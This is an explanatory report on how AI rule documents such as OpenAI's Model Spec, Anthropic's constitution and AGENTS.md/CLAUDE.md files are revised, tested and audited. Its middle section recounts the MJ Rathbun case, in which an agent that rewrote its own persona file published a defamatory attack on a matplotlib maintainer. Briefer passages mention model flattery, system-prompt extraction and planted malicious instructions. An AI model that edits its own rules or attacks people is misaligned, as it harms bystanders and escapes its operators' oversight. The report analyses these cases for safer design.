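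OpenAI's edit to the system prompt made it harder for outsiders to find the cause of the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback, and Fortune reports that he identified changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as a remedy, so a difference between the versions doesn't show that the old wording caused it.

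In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because of a different fault. Like Anthropic's edit, the update was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI said automated monitoring had detected an increase in responses flagged for their content. Such monitoring may not flag a flattering answer.

### Who can change the Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment. Before the second version, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's GitHub repository holds the text and an archive of every version released since the second one, dated 12 February 2025. OpenAI also published test prompts there, with a footnote linking each prompt to the passage it tests.

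*Model Release Notes* summarises the later revisions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System". It added principles for agents, such as preferring reversible actions. |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI expanded the guidance on mental health, added a section on users' real-world relationships, and clarified when a model may follow instructions in a tool's output. |
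| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI clarified how models should treat teenagers and false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for older models. |

The September change to the levels shows why it is useful to record the reasons for a change and its effects. Platform and System rules previously had equal authority. Now a system message, which only OpenAI can write, can't override a Root rule. Someone who saw only the new name could take the change for a cosmetic one.

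Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a broad group from different departments approves the final text, and dozens of people have contributed wording. It doesn't say who belongs to the group or what happens if they disagree. OpenAI argues that wide participation is necessary because nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and their consequences in mind. This resembles the mixed teams the CSB wanted for unusual jobs in chemical plants, although the CSB also wanted people with specific skills.

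OpenAI describes changes to its system prompts in less detail. On 22 January 2026 it announced an update to the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality. In its note on the update, OpenAI said that the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but did not include the old or new wording.

### Tests of the October 2025 revision

The revision of 27 October 2025 is a good one to trace because OpenAI published test results on the same day. OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added examples there of how to acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without endorsing a false belief. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discouraged language that could isolate users or make them depend emotionally on the model. OpenAI placed that section at Root level, so developers and users can't override it.

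OpenAI released an updated GPT-5 on 3 October, 24 days before it published the revision. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the revision made some of the company's "longstanding goals more explicit".

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October model with the version of 15 August. The scores are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies, except in the last row, which is the share of factual questions answered correctly:

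| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, statements of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Factual questions | 46% | 44% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it released the August model, around cases that its existing models handled badly, and then ran them on the August model. That put the August model at a disadvantage, so the gains on a random sample of such conversations would probably be smaller. The results for extremism and factual questions show why a team should also test subjects that it didn't mean to change, although both differences are small.

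Doctors and psychologists also compared the October model with GPT-4o. They found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide. The experts agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases, so even careful human reviewers can disagree about what the rule requires.

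These results are good evidence that the model improved, but they compare two models rather than two versions of the text, so they can't show whether the new wording helped. Neither publication tests the clarified rule about tool outputs, even though that rule matters most to an agent that reads web pages and files.

A trial release also reveals little about rare cases. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, so a team needs a set of difficult test conversations as well.

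### A test suite for the whole document

In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader set of tests for the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads each response and the Model Spec, then gives five scores from 1 to 7. The response counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

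GPT-5 Thinking therefore graded its own answers and got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe had people label sample answers to check the marking guides, but a model may still favour answers that resemble its own. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their developers' published rules, offers a way to check for this. It uses judges from the developer under audit, then adds judges from other organisations for comparison.

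The suite averages fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to measure the effect of rewording a clause. It also leaves out agents and images, and most of its conversations are simple. Guo and Wolfe expect to change the tests as the Model Spec changes. That keeps the tests relevant, but scores from different versions of the suite aren't comparable unless OpenAI also runs the old tests on the new model.

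### Documents that shape a model in training

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is labelled "January 2026". Anthropic describes it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and says all its other guidance and training should be consistent with it. The document covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to it, as did several Claude models.

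A date identifies a version but doesn't show what changed. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, it said it had added a principle on disability rights to the constitution it then used. Outsiders could infer from this that the rest was much the same, but they couldn't be sure.

The publication date also doesn't show when a text began to influence a model. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long document about its values. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) explains that this document was not in the system prompt. The model had learned it in training, as Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed. Anthropic did not publish the full constitution until January 2026. It is more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

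An edited system prompt takes effect in new conversations, but a change to Anthropic's constitution affects only models trained afterward. Claude models use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains later models on the results.

Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the text describes. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. One reason it gives is that it aims to write the text up to three months ahead of its models. Another is that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

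A team can compare a loaded system prompt with its approved version, but when rules are trained into a model, there is no such text to inspect, so the team has to test the model's behaviour. To undo a bad edit, it has to train the model again or return to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because restoring the old sentence doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

An organisation that runs several models may therefore have several versions of its behaviour document in effect at once. It needs to record which version each model was trained on and which system prompt each model currently uses. Otherwise, someone investigating a bad answer could spend days studying a rule that the model never learned.

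## An agent allowed to rewrite its own rules: the MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which was free to edit its own persona file, published an attack on a stranger. Afterwards its operator could not say when two of the most combative lines in the file had appeared, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could each say what they had changed and on what day.

### A rejected contribution

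The stranger was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. He told the story in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Willison's note of the same title (2026) describes how it began. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh recognised the author as an AI agent and closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

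The post was about 1,100 words long, drew on research into Shambaugh and contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. "The Operator Came Forward", a later post by The Shamblog, quotes the statement at length. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did.

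The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its questions about GitHub comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh, which begins with "if". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for those six days.

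### What the file contained

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which has the line "If you change this file, tell the user" near the end and closes with "This file is yours to evolve." Both lines are in OpenClaw's default file, so the operator did not have to do anything unusual to let the agent edit its own rules.

Telling the user about a change is a much weaker safeguard than asking first, because the new text is already in place when the user hears of it. The instruction also doesn't require a record of the change, and it is in the same file that the agent may rewrite.

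Most of the other lines differ from the default. Many closely match a prompt that users can paste into their agent to make it rewrite the file in a livelier voice. The prompt comes from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*.

| Wording in Rathbun's file | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Six lines on tone, including "Brevity is mandatory" | OpenClaw's rewriting prompt, almost word for word |
| "Be resourceful" | The default file, with swearing added |
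| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Unknown; the default has "You're becoming someone" here |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Unknown |
| "Everything else is fair game" | Unknown |

The fourth and fifth rows are the two lines that the operator could not date.

The omissions from Rathbun's file may matter as much as its contents. The official template had a section on boundaries, according to ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*. In one version of the template, that section includes "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", and another part has a warning to be careful with anything public. Rathbun's file has neither the section nor the warning. The rewriting prompt may explain why, because its second instruction is to delete every rule that "sounds corporate" or could appear in an employee handbook. A rule about checking before publishing would fit in most employee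 handbooks. If the prompt did lead to the omissions, a request to change the agent's tone removed a limit on its actions.

The missing rule might not have prevented the attack, since the operator had told the agent not to ask. But it was the line most relevant to what went wrong, and a reviewer comparing the two files would have seen that it was gone.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and it includes a rule against being "an asshole". As in Grok's retired instructions, a general principle appeared alongside more specific lines that conflicted with it. An agent told that it is right and must not let humans bully it can take a rejection as bullying and a public attack as self-defence.

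### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

Much of the evidence that the agent acted on its own comes from its activity on GitHub. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours after it started. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person to have done them by hand. The agent's posts read like AI prose and use straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes. Shambaugh also thinks a troll would have attacked other people and would not have apologised.

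He splits this explanation into two versions but doesn't give separate odds for them. In one, the operator wrote a combative file, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines about being a god and the "1st ammendment" sound like a person wrote them. The operator had an incentive to play down having written them, and if the agent had made the edits, it should have told the operator.

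In the other version, the agent gradually edited itself into that state. The default file encourages editing, many of the lines sound as if a model wrote them, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote a few lines and the agent added others.

The match with OpenClaw's prompt weakens the argument from style. Six of the lines that sound like a model had a published source, so a long period of self-editing isn't needed to explain them. The operator may have pasted in the prompt. The pronouns are weak evidence that the agent then rewrote it. The prompt is written in the user's voice ("If I'm about to do something dumb, say so"), while Rathbun's file is written in the agent's ("If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so"). A model rewriting its own file would naturally make that change, although a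 person could have made it too.

The case that the operator directed the agent rests mostly on things nobody can check. The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the statement and the file. The only logs are of the agent's public activity. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which would give an operator a motive, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably created it.

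In support of the third explanation, he notes that no agent was known to have done this before. He also cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

The low odds on a human impostor seem reasonable. The gap between 75% and 20% is less well supported, because the activity data would look the same whether the agent acted alone or had received a short order. This operator typically wrote five to ten words at a time, which is enough to order an attack. The agent said on GitHub that its operator had corrected it only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes "allegedly" in its title for the case.

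### What a version history would have settled

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the history of SOUL.md. A history that recorded the author, date and text of every edit would have answered most questions about the file.

It would have shown who wrote each line, as long as the operator and the agent used separate accounts, unlike the pipeline's operators at Bellingham, who shared one.

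The operator published the file six days after the attack, and the agent had been running in the meantime. The agent also posted a matching copy after the attack, with the last lines missing. So neither copy establishes what the agent loaded on the day of the attack. The six lines on tone are also hard to date. The attack came early on Wednesday 11 February, going by the activity record. That same day the technology blogger 蚁工厂 (2026) posted a Chinese translation of the rewriting prompt, describing it as the latest from OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. If the prompt was only a few days old, the lines may have entered Rathbun's file just before the attack, or even after it, too late to have caused it.

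If each edit had been dated, an investigator could also have compared the agent's replies to maintainers before and after it. The history would also need to record which model was in use, because the operator kept switching models and some might have been more aggressive than others. A better test would have been to restore each old version of the file, present the agent with the same rejection many times, and count how often it wrote an attack. If the attacks began only with the version that added "Don't stand down", that would be strong evidence that the line caused them.

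None of this would show whether the operator ordered the attack. Showing that would require a log of the messages between the operator and the agent. An anonymous operator could forge a log or a file history, so a copy held by someone else, with its own record of when each version arrived, would be more convincing.

### The case for letting agents edit their own files

OpenClaw agents don't remember earlier sessions, so their files serve as their memory. An agent that could not write to them would have to rediscover everything each session. The Bau Lab describes OpenClaw agents as continuously adapting, for example by installing tools they need. *OpenClaw*, a summary of Steinberger's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, describes an agent that received an audio file although nobody had built a feature for it. The agent identified the format, converted the file and sent it to OpenAI for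 transcription. If it wrote down those steps, it would not have to work them out again. Steinberger said he built self-modifying software without planning it.

Self-editing also lets an agent quickly fix instructions that have gone out of date. If it finds that a test command has a new name, it can correct the instruction at once, while its owner might not notice for weeks.

ClawDocs goes further and says that a soul "is not a configuration file" and should evolve as the agent grows. OpenClaw's templates encourage this view. According to Szczesny's *when llm based software refers to you as my human*, the identity template instructs the agent to fill it in during its first conversation. But SOUL.md does work as configuration in the sense that it affects what the agent does.

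These arguments are stronger for notes than for rules. If a note about audio formats is wrong, the conversion fails and the agent can find the mistake. A rule like "Don't stand down" never produces an error message, and an agent that follows it could even treat criticism as a reason to keep it. Self-editing also makes passing influences last. A post that an agent reads on Moltbook would normally drop out of its context, but if the agent writes the idea into SOUL.md, it will read that idea again in every later session.

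### Separating the proposer from the approver

The usual compromise is to let the agent propose changes and have someone else approve them. The agent can read its rule document but not write to it. To propose a change, it submits the old wording, the new wording and the reason, including any event that prompted the proposal. The approver tests it and decides, and separate software installs the approved text. The rules still benefit from the agent's experience, and each change is authorised before it is made, as the American process-safety rule requires.

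The agent can still correct its notes freely if they are in a separate file from the rules. But the notes need checking, because a note can work as a rule. "Maintainers respond to public pressure" looks like an observation, but an agent that reads it every morning may act on it.

Approval also depends on the approver paying attention. Rathbun's operator wanted fewer questions from the agent and might well have approved "Don't stand down" without much thought. An agent that proposes twenty edits a day would wear down even a careful person. A second model could screen the proposals cheaply, but it may miss the same problems as the first, and the agent's stated reasons might persuade it. It would be safer to use the model to filter out trivial proposals and have a person decide on any that affect what the agent may do in public.

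Some limits should not depend on the file. Nenad N., who is building another agent framework, commented on Shambaugh's post that the whole safety layer "lived inside that document and nowhere else". The commenter has a product to promote, but the point is sound. Software could have held back every blog post that named a real person until the operator had read it, whatever SOUL.md contained. An operator who wanted no interruptions could have switched this check off, but that would have been a deliberate choice.

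### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw has since reworded its default file. The opening lines are now shorter than the copy in Skills421's *interview with creator of openclaw*, from February 2026. OpenClaw has dropped the advice to ask when in doubt and now tells agents to check before public actions "nobody asked for". It is unclear whether the incident prompted this. The new wording is more definite because it doesn't depend on the agent feeling doubt, but it might not have applied to Rathbun's attack. Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent blog posts, so the agent could have counted the attack as one of them.

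Both lines about self-editing are still in the default. OpenClaw promoted the rewriting prompt again in April 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenClaw launches Molty Spicy SOUL prompt* (2026). The guide that contains the prompt recommends keeping instructions "concise and versioned", but the prompt ends with an instruction to save the new file and has no step for keeping the old one. Another line could ask the agent to save a copy of the old file first and show the user every rule it had deleted.

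## Instruction files in code repositories

Public code repositories have the kind of edit history that was missing in the MJ Rathbun case. The version-control program Git records the author, date and exact text of every commit (a saved set of changes). Thousands of projects store an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in Git, and their histories are the largest public record of how people edit rule documents.

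### How often people edit the files, and why

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found one or both files in the main folder of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 most popular repositories, the share was 59.6%. In 81.8% of the projects with such files, someone had edited the instructions after creating them.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 10,659 commits that changed 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 repositories to which coding agents had contributed. The median gap between edits was about one day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and about three days for GitHub Copilot's instruction file. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words. For all three formats, the median edit deleted fewer than 15 words.

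They also had people read 100 of the later edits, of which 92 changed an instruction and 8 only tidied the file. Additions appeared in 66 edits, revisions in 32 and deletions in 19. Revisions came a median of 54.5 hours after the previous edit, which the researchers take as a sign that developers were not repeatedly rewording a prompt until it worked. This is only partly convincing, because the edit history doesn't show how much testing came before a change. A developer can try ten wordings on a laptop and commit only the last.

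Developers' stated reasons for changing rules differ from the reasons found in commit records. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, 78% of whom said they change rules to correct the AI's mistakes, typically by adding a prohibition. But in 1,540 rule changes from open-source projects, the most common reasons were to cover new context (29%) and to add detail (27%). Both findings could be true, since a commit message may describe the new rule without mentioning the mistake that prompted it.

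For 160 of the changes, Cai and colleagues checked how well the project's files complied with the rule before and after. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new text caused the improvement, because a team may write down a convention just as it starts changing its code to follow it.

In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to sort edits to the same 2,303 files into kinds, such as corrections and additions, and compare the quality of the code that agents write after each kind. They have published their design and hypotheses but no results, and they expect to find associations rather than causes.

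Agents that edit their own rules are common well beyond OpenClaw. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits to instruction files carried a coding agent's mark. Outsiders have also planted malicious instructions in files like these, so a reviewer has to check who wrote a line as well as its content.

### Why the files keep growing

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions instead of whole files. The study split every version of the instruction files in 1,867 repositories into separate instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew 226% over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39.

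Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in commits that removed at least 75% of a file's instructions. Chakrabarti excludes these rewrites because nobody judged the instructions one by one, and uses the remaining 40,355 deletions to estimate a deletion hazard. This is the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given age if it has survived until then. Age is the number of commits to the file since the instruction appeared.

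The best-fitting curve is h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a), where h(a) is the chance that an instruction is deleted at age a, counted in commits. The chance is about 5.8% at the first commit after the instruction appears, halves roughly every three commits, and is down to 0.8% by the tenth. It falls so quickly that the risks at all later ages add up to very little. Multiplying the survival chances at every age gives 74.5%, so about three quarters of instructions would stay for good unless someone rewrote the file.

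Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a rule. Suppose a maintainer finds the line "Always run the formatter twice" and wonders whether the project still needs it. Deleting the line and running the agent is a poor test because another line may have the same effect, as with Grok's retired instructions. To be sure, the maintainer would have to test every combination of lines, and a file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion. Leaving the line in does almost no immediate harm. A maintainer who knows the line was added because one version of the formatter missed some files can check whether the project still uses that version.

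Other explanations fit the evidence less well. People delete new rules more often than old ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rules mostly went out of date as projects changed. The effect of age also remains after accounting for file size, which we would not expect if maintainers simply had too little time for a growing file.

The explanation that bad rules get deleted early and good ones survive is harder to rule out. It fits very badly in Chakrabarti's main analysis. In a second analysis, which combines the repositories differently, it comes close to the preferred explanation, scoring 0.54 against 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. That fits the theory about memory, but they may also feel less entitled to delete a colleague's rule. Forgotten reasons probably explain part of the growth,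 but this evidence doesn't show how much.

Projects write down few reasons for their instructions. Zarzycki used a language model to label the text and found that 74.0% of directives give no reason, and that only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and found them in 0.9% of instructions. The two studies' results on reasons differ mainly because a model can detect a reason that contains none of the search phrases.

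Rewriting the whole file shortens it only temporarily. In 52 files with enough history before and after their first rewrite, the rewrite cut the median file by 73%, but growth then resumed. Rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that people later added back, so some of those rules had evidently been needed.

### Keeping the reason with the rule

Chakrabarti tested comments as a remedy, borrowing the idea from programming, where they explain code to people and the computer ignores them. In a simulation, one model maintained a prompt for a second model, whose answers had to meet two or three requirements that the first model couldn't see. After each round, the first model received only vague complaints, such as that the number of sentences was wrong, and could add or delete instructions. In some runs, it also attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that led to it.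 Software removed the comments before the second model read the prompt.

After 51 rounds, prompts without comments held about three times as many instructions as they needed, while prompts with comments held only 1.4% more than they needed. Both kinds met only 44% of the requirements, so the extra instructions did not help. Unlike a real project, the test had few requirements, and they never changed.

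A smaller trial used 11 real instruction files, with reasons for the instructions reconstructed from each project's history. When the model pruning the files had these reasons, agents satisfied 44.2% of the instructions tested, compared with 37.6% when it did not. With the unpruned files, agents satisfied 42.1%, so most of the benefit of having reasons came from avoiding the harm done by pruning without them. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

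*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a fuller record for each rule: an owner, a reason, the failure it should prevent, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. The deletion condition is the most useful addition, because whoever writes a rule usually knows what would make it unnecessary. A note such as "Delete when we stop supporting Python 3.9" is quick to write and could save a later maintainer hours of work.

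### Text that doesn't match the code

An instruction file also describes the project, and those descriptions can be wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/", in 3,346 open-source projects. A program could not find 5.3% of the paths. When the researchers read a sample of the missing paths, they found that only 42% were real errors. The rest were mostly examples, placeholders or paths outside the repository. The researchers therefore estimate that the true error rate is about 2.2%, similar to their estimate of 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people.

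The file histories show that a little over half of the real errors were in the text from the start, for instance because the file described a folder that the team planned but never built. A reviewer could have caught these before approving the file. The others are factual drift, meaning the statements were correct when written and became wrong later.

Of 44,732 statements that were correct when written, 2.6% went out of date during the study. Developers fixed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The ones they missed then tended to stay wrong, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The best time to correct an instruction file is therefore during the change that makes it wrong. The study followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so it can't show how accurate the files are after several years.

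Rules about the code were much less accurate than descriptions of its layout. Ghimire and Damian also tested 184 rules about which parts of a project may use which others. At least 33 (18%) were already broken the day they were written, and in 26 of those cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned a standard software library from its business code, which already used it in 107 places, so an agent working there sees existing code that contradicts the rule.

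Many of these rules describe the code a team wants to have one day. Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the goal, the current exceptions, and the direction in which the code should move. The text would then be true from the start, and the agent would have some basis for treating old and new code differently.

Some of this checking is easy to automate. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, took a program built to find outdated references in READMEs and ran it unchanged on the instruction files of 356 repositories. In 23.0% of them, it flagged at least one reference to a function, file or other piece of code that no longer existed. That figure counts repositories with any stale reference, so it isn't directly comparable to an error rate of 2.2%. Only 1.3% of the references themselves were stale. One of the two researchers inspected 50 flagged references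 and found that 32 were in fact stale. The program also misses any reference that someone added after first creating the file. A team could still run it on every proposed change and have a person look at what it flags.

Even a rare error can do damage, because an agent that follows outdated text may produce code that looks fine. *Codified Context* (2026) reports two such cases from a single project. In one, a document about combat in a game still described character statistics that the developer had replaced, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and the fault appeared only in testing. The project now has a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but the matching document hasn't.

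### Copies that diverge

Coding agents look for instruction files under different names, so a project may keep the same rules in several files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 instruction files in four formats from a sample of 1,000 repositories. They paired sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository, and two people compared 386 of the pairs. In 62 of these (16.1%), the guidance diverged, meaning that an agent would act differently depending on which section it read.

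Dawarich, an app for recording where a person has been, has conflicting instruction files. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, but its CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. Two developers using different agents could end up reformatting each other's work.

The 16.1% is not an error rate. The researchers found no pair with instructions that were impossible for an agent to follow together. Half of the pairs applied to different folders or components, where the team may want different rules. The figure also counts pairs of sections, so it doesn't give the share of projects with a problem.

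The copies can easily diverge by accident because they don't look alike. In projects that had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, the two files covered almost the same topics, but most of their headings differed. Someone who updates "Running tests" in one file may not notice "Test commands" in the other.

The simplest remedy is to keep the instructions in one file. In Zarzycki's census, 2,388 repositories had both files, and in 72% of them one file just pointed to the other. If both files need their own text, anyone reviewing one should have to open the other too.

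### How wording changes obedience

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the phrasing of a rule affects whether agents follow it when its meaning stays the same. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had instruction files, and added one rule as the last line of the file. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly under the first line of every Python function it added or changed, which a program can check without any judgement.

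The researchers tested four wordings of the rule, running each one three times on every task with four combinations of model and harness, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session passed only if every function the agent changed had the comment. The table shows the percentage of sessions that passed, excluding those in which the agent changed no Python function.

| Wording of the rule | Opus 5, Claude Code | Sonnet 5, Claude Code | gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code |
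|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without...") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Tsuchida and colleagues measure effect size with a rank correlation that compares two wordings task by task. A value of 1 means the first wording did better on every task where the results differed, and 0 means the differences cancelled out. The direct wording did better than the conditional one, with correlations of 0.65 on Opus 5, 0.89 on Sonnet 5 and 0.88 on gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule, so wording made no detectable difference.

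Adding a reason to a rule had no consistent effect on obedience. It made no difference on Opus 5 (0.00), lowered obedience on Sonnet 5 (0.70 in favour of leaving the reason out), and raised it on gpt-oss-120b (0.82 in favour of including the reason). This is an argument for recording reasons where maintainers can read them but the agent can't, as in Chakrabarti's simulation, because a reason the agent can read could change how well it follows the rule.

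The prohibition did badly on Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, so developers who respond to each mistake by adding another "never" may get poor results with these models. But the experiment tested only one sentence per style, and the prohibition contained a double negative, "never... without". A plain ban such as "Never edit generated files" might do much better. The experiment also covered only one, rather artificial rule, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both Claude models.

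Even so, the result is further evidence against exempting rewordings from review as replacements in kind. All four sentences express the same instruction, but their pass rates on Sonnet 5 ranged from 17% to 72%. An editor who turned the direct sentence into the prohibition would probably call the change stylistic.

### Testing whether an old rule is still needed

Teams write many rules to correct one model's habits, and then the model changes. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) examined whether such rules still had any effect. The case study covers six weeks in one private repository of notes, job applications and scripts, which three AI tools edited every day under shared rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures and their fixes, and later replayed five of the failures.

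Each replay used two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, with only the fix added to one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy. The table shows how often the old failure came back.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a new task guide and leaving the old number of guides in other documents | Code check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
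| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Code check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive Git command | Code that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would run | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

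The code check on the number of guides clearly worked. It rejected the commit and printed the lines that were wrong, and the agent corrected them. With an older model, Sonnet 5, the em-dash check also caught a violation, which the agent removed.

The written rule about running times failed. Sonnet 5.5 never attempted the estimation task, because another rule required it to put off optional work near a deadline and the computer's clock made some old deadlines look close. The older Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates at least twice the real time in two out of three runs, both with the rule and without it.

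Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that code checks worked where a written rule did not, but the numbers are tiny, and the checks and the rule dealt with different problems. A program can count guides or find a dash, but it can't determine whether an estimate is too high before the task has run. The checks also made mistakes. The program that blocked destructive commands once stopped a harmless edit because its text quoted such a command, and it missed the same command when an extra option came first.

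The results also suggest that the rule about reversed decisions is no longer needed, since Sonnet 5.5 read the latest entry first in all six runs. That was the only written rule whose removal the replay really tested on the current model. Three runs are very few for such a decision, because a failure that still happens one time in ten has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### Audits for stale text

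The same repository had a monthly audit, in which a model read the documentation and looked for statements that were no longer true. To measure how much it found, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran it on a copy with 47 known stale statements and 20 errors planted for the test. Three models did three runs each:

| Model | Known stale statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
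| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so a person could act on them without wasting much time. But a report with no findings would be little evidence that there were no problems, because even the best model missed half of the real ones. Combining the results of three runs of that model raised the share it found to 64%. All nine runs missed the same 12 of the 47 known problem statements. The true share found may be lower, since 22 of the 47 came from an earlier audit of the same kind.

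The models did better on the planted errors, most of which contradicted another file or a folder listing. They found every wrong timetable but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. A team that tests its audit by planting easy errors will therefore overestimate how well the audit works. It makes sense to have ordinary code check whatever it can, such as paths and counts, and to use a model for the rest.

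### When to remove a rule

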